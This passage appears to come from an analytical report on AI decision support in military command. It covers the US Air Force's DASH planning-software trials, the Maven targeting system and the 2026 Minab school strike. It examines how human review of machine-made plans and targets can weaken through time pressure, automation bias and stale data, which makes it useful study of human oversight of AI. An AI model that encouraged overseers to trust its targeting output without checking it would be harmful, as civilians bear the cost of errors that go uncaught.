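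One brigade's experience can't represent the whole Army, as the author says. The 25th Infantry Division demonstrated a fully digital chain, but largely in training and with engineers and funding that ordinary units lack. The comparison suggests that the technology can work, but that many units may not yet have the support to use it.

### Machines as subordinates

Jensen and Kwon suggest ending the competition between junior officers and machines by treating machines as a kind of junior officer. A soldier could give a commander's intent to a swarm of drones, stating the objective, its purpose and any limits. The swarm would work out how to achieve the objective and could report the odds of success before acting. This report would partly serve the same purpose as the objection that Boyd allows a subordinate to raise before accepting a mission.

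Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues similarly argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that as machines become more autonomous, the person should move from control to command, which means setting the intent, acceptable risk and desired outcome. Diplomats and scholars have long argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, without agreeing on what it requires. Hepworth and colleagues think the phrase assumes machines of limited ability with a person managing their every move.

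Machines fit this role only in part. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether a machine can satisfy the principles of mission command, and for several principles they answer "yes and no", depending on the machine's task and its place among the people around it. Commander's intent is an example. A person ordered to "stop traffic on the coast road" understands without being told that this does not mean shelling an ambulance. Jensen and Kwon propose giving machines this understanding through a store of past cases and exercises. Boyd thought officers needed years of training together to acquire it, and nobody yet knows whether stored examples can replace that training in a situation they don't cover.

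A commander comes to trust a lieutenant by watching how the lieutenant behaves under strain. Trust in a machine would have to rest on tests instead, and a software update can immediately make earlier tests out of date.

Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use, holds that a commander has authority, responsibility and accountability. A commander can give a machine authority to choose a route or a target, but can't give it accountability. If a lieutenant on the coast road fires on a family's car, the commander can demand an explanation and a court can try the lieutenant. The commander also answers for the order and the supervision. If a swarm does the same under the same order, the only people left to answer are the commander and those who designed, tested and approved the swarm, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen that shot.

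If an army held the commander responsible for everything the swarm does, sensible commanders would restrict it tightly and return from mission command to detailed control. If the army instead excused commanders who followed the approved procedure, the victims' family might find that nobody answers for the deaths. Kahn and colleagues point to part of a solution by attributing harm to the senior organisation when its official procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. To apply this in practice, an army would have to record who approved the machine, for which tasks and on what evidence, before giving it a commander's intent to carry out.

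## The US Air Force's DASH experiments with machine-made plans

The US Air Force has compared the speed of working planning software with that of its own staff, whereas the Mosaic wargames had only a simple stand-in for such software. In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas, companies write software for one planning task. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try it in a simulated war.

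The Air Force's model of command and control contains 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Each trial in 2025 covered one of them. If an enemy radar starts transmitting near a planned bomber route, for example, software for the first task lists what the force is able and permitted to do about it, such as bombing it, jamming it or flying around it. For the second task, which the Air Force calls "match effectors", software ranks the aircraft, ships and other systems that could do the job. For the third, it builds a course of action by adding the tankers, jammers, routes and timings that the attack needs.

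| Round | Task | Teams writing software | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forerunner, September 2024 | Build courses of action | 8 companies, 1 military | No figures |
| DASH-1, April 2025 | List possible actions | 4 companies, 1 military | Decisions seven times faster with software |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 6 companies, 1 military | Staff: 3 options in about 16 minutes; software: 10 in about 8 seconds |
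| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build courses of action | 6 companies, 1 military | Staff: about 19 minutes, 48% of options viable; best software: 97% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 6 companies, 1 military | One officer's team did five or six tasks in the time of one |
| DASH, July 2026 | Position and supply forces | Several companies | No speed or accuracy figures |

The Air Force planned to measure speed, correctness, completeness, user experience, how many chances to act the teams missed and how confident operators were in the results, according to calls for bids listed by BidNet Direct. It has released only a few of these measurements, which it calls initial, and appears to have published no technical report. Most of the figures come from officers' remarks to journalists or from articles by Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that hosts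 the trials.

### What the software took over

The software took over drafting and ranking options. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* described the goal as an AI staff officer that drafts plans, rather than an AI commander that orders the use of lethal force. Some officers hoped the software would do more. After the 2024 forerunner, Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the work, said that some teams had produced software that "made the decision for the human", which he called a big deal. Henley quotes him in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* but doesn't specify which decision he meant. He may not have meant the decision to attack, since choosing a supporting aircraft is also a decision in the Air Force's model.

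Speed was the main reason for the trials, but workload mattered too. Senior Airman Besner Carranza, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that the job was difficult "because we get so many taskings at once".

### From seven times faster to four hundred

In DASH-1, a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Cannon said the software's errors were on par with human error. But the staff always used the software second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of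 the software.

Before DASH-2, developers watched battle managers work unaided. They then improved their software over repeated 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the people who would use it. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense the best-known result, published in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That made the software about 120 times faster overall and about 400 times faster per plan.

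Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster, while Carranza said the unaided process took about ten minutes. The speakers may have been describing different software or timing the process from different points. No method has been published, so the ratio of 400 is best read as one general's estimate.

Accounts of the errors also differ. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software's accuracy was on par with people's. Claude said that the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both accounts could be right if the staff's plans had just as many faults. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

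In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a faulty plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. Such a plan can look sound until someone considers the weather, because the weapon suits the target, so catching the fault takes more expertise than catching an absurd one. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in every check.

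Captain Steven Mohan, another of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools also produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message. A missed message may do more harm than a faulty plan, because the officer then has no plan to question.

### The 97 per cent result

British operators joined the Americans and Canadians in DASH-3. The tasks ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel that was adrift. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce plans and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 per cent for the best software. Ohlund said that the machines produced plans in under a minute and were "up to 90% faster". The two speed figures do not quite match, because a 90 per cent cut from 19 minutes leaves almost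 two minutes.

The comparison is between the best software tool and the human staff as a whole, which favours the machines because the tool was chosen after the results were known. The Air Force has not released the other tools' scores, and some of those tools may have done no better than the staff. It also has not published how it judged whether a plan was viable, or how many plans each percentage is based on.

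Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had put the staff under stress and deliberately taken them outside their normal training, with a one-hour limit and problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare. Most participants knew air operations best, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone used unclassified approximations because the real networks and weapons data are classified.

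People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, the staff forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best software retained all of it. But the winning company had first reworked the whole package, standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its program could use. The 97 per cent is therefore partly due to the people who prepared the data, and the software's planning time of a minute or less excludes their work. In a war, weapons run out and orders change, so somebody would have to keep preparing new data.

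The high score also does not show that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus.

He reported no hallucinations, the plausible inventions that language models sometimes produce, but said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Even if software did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, only about 67 per cent of plans (0.97¹³) would be free of errors, assuming that errors at different steps are unrelated and nobody corrects them.

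These caveats weaken the claim that software generally plans better than officers. The software may have a real advantage on unfamiliar problems with a lot of new data and little time, and a major war would produce many such problems. The officers' descriptions are more modest than the headline figure. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, much as the Mosaic players had described theirs. She said this increased her trust in the system.

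### Joining the steps together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger version, MASH (the M stands for "Multi"), which passed each problem through three tools from different companies. An "orchestrator" built by the Air Force Research Laboratory carried data between the tools. Members of the Space Force took part as operators for the first time.

The only figures come from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking a week earlier and could finish five or six in that time with the software. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes him and an official who noticed a marked rise in the number and quality of plans in the second week, though the team had also had a week's practice by then. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple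 AI tools*, 2026).

Sochia's estimate is close to the seven-fold gain in DASH-1. Both measure people working with software, whereas the 400-fold figure measures the output of software alone. The tasks differed and the evidence is thin, but one would expect such a gap if people spent most of the remaining time reading, choosing and correcting.

The latest round, in July 2026, was small. Govly lists a maximum award of $36,000 per company and $216,000 in total. According to the summary on Sweetspot (2026), the round concerned a decision called "Posture and Sustain Assets", though a photograph caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026) describes tools for recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. The rules of engagement changed while the simulation was running. The article gives no results for speed or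 validity, but it quotes an officer who said the framework would let the Air Force move validated tools to the classified networks used in combat. Ohlund wants future trials to concentrate on ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those would be harder to score, because a percentage of valid plans means little when experts disagree about which plans are valid.

The solicitation for that round, reproduced by FedOps (2026), treats decision advantage as relative to the adversary. The published results compare the software only with Air Force staff, so they cannot show how either would perform against an adversary with its own planning software.

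### Sixteen minutes out of sixty

Suppose that a force needs 60 minutes to go from detecting a target to striking it, and that planning takes 16 of them. The 16 minutes are Claude's figure for the staff in DASH-2, but the 60 are invented. Software that plans in eight seconds would shorten the cycle to 44 minutes and 8 seconds. Making planning 120 times faster would therefore make the whole cycle about 1.36 times faster.

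Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if planning takes up a share p of the cycle and becomes s times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times faster. Here p is 16/60 and s is 120. Even instant planning would leave the other 44 minutes, so making the software faster still would barely shorten the cycle. The same software would speed up the cycle more if the other steps were shorter.

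The calculation so far assumes that nobody checks the plans. Claude insisted that a person would have to check them "for the foreseeable future". The software saves 15 minutes and 52 seconds but produces ten plans, so a single officer who spends 95 seconds on each uses up the whole saving. That is not long to consider the weather, the fuel, the enemy's defences and the people near the target. The table shows what happens if a proper check takes three minutes per plan, which is also an invented figure.

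| How the staff check ten plans | Time for checking | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One officer checks all ten | 30 min | 74 min |
| One officer checks the three that the software ranks highest | 9 min | 53 min |
| Five officers check two each | 6 min | 50 min |
| One officer skims each for 30 seconds | 5 min | 49 min |
| One officer checks only the top-ranked plan | 3 min | 47 min |
| Nobody checks | 0 min | 44 min |

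If one officer fully checks the plans, the cycle takes 14 minutes longer than it did without the software. This slightly overstates the difference, because a commander would also want to review plans written by people. But officers test much of a plan as they write it, and there would be three plans to review instead of ten.

An officer who is short of time can speed up the cycle, without being ordered to, by checking fewer plans or checking them less carefully. Checking only the top-ranked plan is reasonable if the ranking is good, since the force will carry out only one, but the ranking then determines which plan the officer sees. Adding officers preserves the full check but requires the staff that the software was supposed to save.

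The volume was far greater in DASH-2, where two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person with three minutes per problem would have 0.6 seconds to review each solution. In its call for bids for the course-of-action trial, posted on BidNet Direct, the Air Force had predicted that there would be more plans than people could analyse by hand. It suggested displaying them as a hypergraph, a diagram in which one link can join many items. Such a diagram may help an officer compare plans, but it won't reveal a consideration that the software left out of all of them.

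More accurate software also makes checking seem less worthwhile. If 70 per cent of plans are valid, an officer who spends three minutes on each finds a bad one about every 10 minutes. If 97 per cent are valid, the officer finds one about every 100 minutes. A superior who sees an hour pass without a correction may conclude that the officer is only causing delay. Whether that is right depends on the harm a bad plan would do, because 100 minutes is a long time to spend preventing a wasted sortie but not to spend preventing the loss of an aircrew.

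Some checks could be automatic. For example, a program could reject any plan that sends an infrared-guided weapon through cloud, and Claude expects developers to add checks like this. They would catch the faults that somebody has foreseen, and officers would look for the rest.

Operators may struggle to find flaws in the software's plans. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he would instinctively send a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He valued software that could suggest such options, but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software therefore helps him most with unfamiliar systems, where he is least able to tell whether its plan would work. The DASH-3 staff, who made valid plans less than half the time, would presumably have had similar trouble judging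 the software's plans for the same problems.

*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an earlier Army trial that came closer to testing people and software on a complete job. Two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels at Fort Leavenworth did the same brigade planning, one by hand and the other with planning software. The quality of their work was comparable, and the experimenters found no evidence that the software encouraged formulaic planning. Because only one team used each method, the trial could not separate the effect of the software from differences between the officers.

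The DASH trials did not test how well people check machine-made plans. The Air Force has published nothing on how long operators examined each plan, how many faults they caught, or whether they looked less carefully as their trust grew. Officers seem likely to use the saved time for more attacks. Ohlund welcomed the output of DASH-2 because it would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously", and Sochia measured the benefit of MASH in extra taskings, at about ten minutes each instead of nearly an hour. The Air Force could test the check at that pace by hiding a known number of flawed plans among sound ones and counting how many the officers catch.

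## The Maven targeting system, from army exercises to the 2026 war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, like DASH, grew out of trials in which military users and programmers worked side by side. A faulty plan in a DASH trial could not kill anyone, but US forces have since used Maven in war. On 28 February 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, opened a campaign against Iran. Its staff had used Maven to prepare the attack. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one of the buildings they hit was a primary school.

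Maven is a decision-support system, so officers formally kept lethal authority in this war. It is less clear how closely they examined what they approved.

### What Maven does and where people approve

Robert Work set up the project behind Maven in 2017 and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes Maven's development. Cukor, an intelligence officer, wanted to connect intelligence analysis more closely to operations. He found allies in the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, and the work shifted from helping analysts to helping artillery units choose and hit targets. At least 21 companies contributed. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main supplier of the user interface and workflow software.

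The table shows how a target moves through the system. It combines Probasco's description of the Army's version with later accounts from NDTV and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Collects satellite images, video and other data, and highlights possible military objects | Analysts review the highlighted images |
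| Fix and track | Gives objects a confidence score and shows them on a map with friendly forces | Analysts decide what each object is and where it is |
| Target | Ranks options, suggests weapons and sends the request up the chain of command | Targeting staff and lawyers review it; a commander approves it, refuses it or asks a superior |
| Engage | Passes the approved target to a firing unit | A crew launches the weapon |
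| Assess | Stores reports on the damage | Analysts judge whether the strike worked |

People act at every step, but largely on what Maven shows them. The system combines more than 150 kinds of data and sits between the original intelligence and the later reviews, the Los Angeles Times reported. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander may therefore be looking at the same record. If each of them independently missed one error in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand. But if the record is wrong and nobody checks it against other sources, all three will miss the error.

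A confidence score rates the identification of an object and does not account for who is near it. As NDTV points out, a high score does not prove that an attack is lawful.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the U.S. Department of War, the series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters and now takes place three times a year. Units start with simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets. In one recent exercise, an artillery brigade practised deploying a rocket launcher from a transport aircraft while receiving target data through Maven.

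The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to fit the exercises. Engineers sat beside the troops, taught them to use the software and noted what annoyed them. The corps judged progress by how efficiently its targeting worked, and let the developers change direction whenever that helped.

Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a US cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell handled time-critical targets, which may move or disappear before a weapon arrives, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

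If the comparison is sound, the corps did the same work with 1 per cent of the people. But Probasco does not specify whether "performance" means speed, accuracy or the number of targets. The Iraq cell worked against an enemy who was hiding and shooting back, while the corps fired at practice targets. The corps's 20 people also had company engineers beside them, and Probasco does not make clear whether the count includes them. Probasco interviewed the people involved to explain how the Pentagon bought and built the software, and did not test it. Still, the reduction in staff would be large even if the corps had really needed 200 people.

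Most of that saving probably came from cutting clerical work. Without Maven, staff collect data by hand, seek permission, match weapons to targets and pass on the results, much as the paratroopers of the 82nd Airborne copied positions into notebooks. Automating these tasks delegates no lethal authority, but it removes people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

Army leaders hope to go much further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. That would be one decision every 3.6 seconds, or one every 72 seconds per person if 20 people divided the work equally. An analyst can reject an obvious tractor much faster than that, but 72 seconds is very little time to work out who is inside a house. The difficulty of the goal therefore depends on how many of the decisions are easy rejections, which Probasco does not report. She presents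 the figure as an ambition and does not indicate that any exercise has reached it.

Many of the troops were sceptical of Maven at first, and one soldier said it didn't work. With experience they came to use its algorithms selectively, and operators switched some off when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. When changing weather made one algorithm perform worse, soldiers worked with the developers to improve it. This is good evidence that people who use such a system regularly can keep their own judgment. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the troops could see the results of each exercise and had ready access to the developers.

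General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the corps, later led Central Command. Admiral Brad Cooper had succeeded him by the time of the war with Iran, and the Pentagon was rapidly making Maven central to its operations. Probasco had called the system's long-term prospects unclear in 2024, but CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes that the Pentagon decided to make it a formal programme of record, a status that usually brings regular funding.

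### The opening of Operation Epic Fury

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days. If about 1,000 came on the first day, the other 37 days averaged about 324 each. Kane and Chaudhry write that the opening tempo was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Software alone cannot explain that tempo, since a force also needs enough missiles, aircraft and crews to strike 1,000 targets in a day.

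They also repeat a claim from the book *Project Maven* that the programme has raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. If that is right, Maven could supply targets about 15 times as fast as US forces struck them on an average day of the campaign. Choosing targets would then no longer have been the slowest part of the process, and officers could have spent longer on each one without delaying any aircraft.

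Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, within Maven to "generate and prioritize" targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They and several later accounts rely on the same March report in the *Washington Post*, so the repetition adds little independent support. NDTV places Claude "at the heart" of Maven. NBC News reported only that Palantir's software relies on it "in part", which fits better with Maven's history, since the system already had image-recognition algorithms and workflow software from other companies. The Pentagon has been in dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use. By May, it had cleared eight AI suppliers for its most secret networks, up from one.

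A language model could summarise reports, compare targets with the aims of a campaign or draft a ranked list. Public accounts do not show which of these Claude did, or how often officers changed the result. Kane and Chaudhry worry that staff will defer to a model that writes fluently and supplies precise coordinates. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark tests what models remember, whereas Maven works from military records, so it gives a poor estimate of how often Claude made mistakes in the war. However, their concern about deference does not depend on the figure.

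Cooper explained the software's purpose in a March video message quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). He said that AI tools sifted large amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This is almost the definition of decision superiority in *Joint Vision 2020*. Cooper also said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). No public evidence contradicts him, but his statement leaves open how long those people spent on each target and what they looked at.

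### The 86-second figure

A much-quoted estimate from an article in War on the Rocks is "roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision", which comes from dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by 1,000 strikes. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that Central Command worked like one person who prepared nothing in advance and considered one target at a time.

If N teams work in parallel on T targets over a day, each team has N × 86,400/T seconds per target. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions, all of which are invented.

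| Assumption | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One team works all day and night and approves everything | 86 seconds |
| 20 teams work in parallel | 29 minutes |
| 20 teams reject one target for every one they approve | 14 minutes |
| 20 teams work in parallel, and half the targets were ready beforehand | 58 minutes for each of the rest |
| One commander approves every target within a 16-hour day | 58 seconds |

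None of these is a measured review time. The last row is a reminder that the work of parallel teams may still have to pass through one commander. That commander may also have approved a long list days earlier, in which case the number of strikes on the day doesn't indicate how long the approval took.

The known facts about the preparation support neither extreme. Central Command vetted targets before the war, and the record of the Minab site was years old. But officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. NDTV reported that targeting decisions went from days to seconds, which goes well beyond what the officials said. They were describing the preparation of lists, which is a different task from reviewing a single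 target.

The War on the Rocks article concludes that armed forces can't keep their present standard of oversight and also use AI at machine speed. This is too pessimistic for fixed targets. If a proper review takes two hours of staff time, 25 people working eight-hour weekdays can complete a thousand reviews in two weeks. A force that chooses when to attack can do that work beforehand. The article's argument is stronger for targets that can't be reviewed in advance, such as a missile launcher that appears in the middle of the war.

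### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. Some earlier reports put the total close to 200.

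The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that it might never be possible to establish what happened. But weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the missiles were American.

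Cooper ordered an investigation in March and assigned it to an Air Force general from outside his command. The general's findings went to Central Command in April. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. The Pentagon had still not published the investigation by late October, so most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials, some of them directly involved. They had better access than anyone else who has spoken, but outsiders cannot check which findings they left out.

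### Records that nobody corrected

The best-supported finding is that the US record of the site was out of date, because anyone can see in commercial satellite images that the site had changed. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

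Another Bloomberg investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), cites people familiar with the inquiry, who said an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database, so the remark never reached commanders. Others reviewed the same building several times over the following years, they said, without updating the database.

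The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to type in corrections. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, described its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. A more automated replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some of the targeting data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence needed more than a year to update its critical targets there.

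So the weakness is older than Maven. Maven let staff use these records faster, but updating them remained slow. Staff who spend several hours preparing a list may notice an old entry and ask about it. When the same work takes minutes, someone has to set aside time to check for old entries.

The analyst had shown the initiative expected of junior people under mission command, but the warning was lost because it was in the wrong database. Whether a machine could do the analyst's job made no difference to that outcome.

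### Human checks that failed or never took place

Under US doctrine, commanders are responsible for the decision to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. They can also order target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. Vetting is optional, though a former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the war. Either the vetting did not cover the school or it missed the evidence, and in both cases haste in the final days is an incomplete explanation.

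No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had built up teams for this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021. The teams mapped where civilians were and suggested ways to attack that were less dangerous to them. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and commanders chose not to involve it in planning the attack.

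Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the preceding year. That does not prove it would have saved this school, a question Bloomberg's sources left open. A specialist who relied on the same database might also have missed the school. But mapping the civilians around a target involves checking more than the military's label for it, and a football pitch at this site had been visible in satellite images for eight years.

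Such a check need not have delayed the war. If comparing a building with a recent image takes 10 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, or about one working day for 20 people. The compound in Minab was also a fixed target, so checking it first would not have risked losing it.

### What Maven contributed

The evidence about Maven's part in the error is much weaker. Officials said the Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and "ultimately emerged" as one of the recommended targets for the first day. EconoTimes reported that Maven had recommended the school, but the original account allows that staff using Maven could have made the recommendation themselves. The New Indian Express and NDTV note that public reporting does not establish that AI selected the school. General David Petraeus, a retired head of Central Command, has said he believes a human made the final decision,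 though he did not claim to be reporting the inquiry's findings.

Officials said that some users at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but could not explain why. Palantir replied that the data in the system, and the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence, were not its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' ideas about such tools often differ from what the contract says.

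Palantir and the officials can both be right. If both accounts are accurate, staff had in practice delegated a check to a machine that was not performing it. This resembles the form of automation bias in which people overlook a problem because the machine has raised no alarm. It is more dangerous than giving the task to a mediocre checker, who would at least have caught some errors.

An all-human staff might have made the same mistake with the same database, so AI was probably not a necessary cause of the strike. The software processed a military label that people had entered and failed to correct; it did not invent a target, as a hallucinating language model might. More likely, the short preparation and the misplaced trust did harm by removing some of the remaining chances to notice the mistake.

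The UN mission focused on the attacker's duty to verify the target, whatever tools it used. On 17 September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It had examined Minab and a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence", while the Pentagon officials described an accumulation of smaller errors. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof at a criminal trial. The White House dismissed the finding and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

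### The hearing of September 2026

In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. On 16 September, the day before the UN mission announced its finding, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot pass laws, held a hearing on the wider subject. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), described the topic as the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI.

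Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses argued human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Minab supports their argument, since people approved the strike and their approval did not protect the school. It is weaker support for the headline's warning about speed, because the contrary evidence had been available for years and people had ample time to authenticate the target before Maven ranked it.

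Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, turned to what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Four answers would settle much of the argument over Minab:

- how long each reviewer had the school's file open
- how old the newest image in it was
- how many proposed targets the reviewers refused that week
- whether a person or the software put the site on the list for the first day

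Central Command could probably answer all four without revealing how Maven works.

### The case for speed

The military's best argument is that a fast opening attack can save lives. Planners chose targets they thought would paralyse Iranian forces before Iran could respond, and a missile launcher destroyed on the first morning cannot fire at a US base or a neighbouring city that night. This is plausible, but Cooper's public statement included no estimate of the lives saved, and any estimate would require a credible account of how Iran would have responded to a slower campaign.

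The argument also concerns how quickly the missiles arrive, which is separate from how quickly staff choose the targets. A force can spend three months checking a list of targets, then strike them all within an hour and surprise the enemy just as much. Preparation had to be fast in February mainly because the administration wanted a very large attack soon. But for new targets that appeared after the fighting began, quick selection may well have protected people.

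Advocates also expect software to make targeting more accurate. Kurilla credited the tools in Scarlet Dragon with improving the "speed and precision of targeting teams", and Probasco describes the manual process as open to error at every stage. Both claims are reasonable, but a more accurate target list does not guarantee fewer mistaken strikes, because hurried reviewers may miss more of the errors that remain. Suppose staff prepare 1,000 targets by hand, 10 of them wrong, and careful reviewers catch 8, leaving 2 mistakes. If software halves the errors to 5 but hurried reviewers catch only 2, 3 remain. Reviewers as careful as before would catch 4 of the 5, leaving 1.

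Changes since the strike suggest how AI could help with the review. Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The War on the Rocks article proposes going further, with an AI that keeps challenging each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

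These checks will do most good if they draw on sources outside the military's own records, because comparing a stale database with itself won't reveal that it is out of date. Some targeting experts want software to compare the records automatically with public sites such as Google Maps and pass any anomaly to a person. Staff may trust the new function too much, as some trusted the old system, but it would at least check for outdated records.

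The Pentagon introduced an effort along these lines in late June 2026, using AI agents, the Los Angeles Times reported. The same week, Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, described an agent tool with a different emphasis and noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such software. The aim of "within seconds" applies to producing options, not approving them. A commander who has just lost sight of a moving launcher could use new options that quickly. For fixed sites, Central Command already had more than 1,000 targets for a single day, but it lacked an up-to-date description of one of them, in Minab.

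## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

An Israeli intelligence officer who served during the war in Gaza told journalists that he spent about 20 seconds on each person listed by software before the air force bombed their homes. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account of their methods, and the records that could settle the dispute are secret. The public has no similar account of how long US officers looked at each target in Iran.

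The war began after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and took some 240 hostages.

### Listing buildings and people

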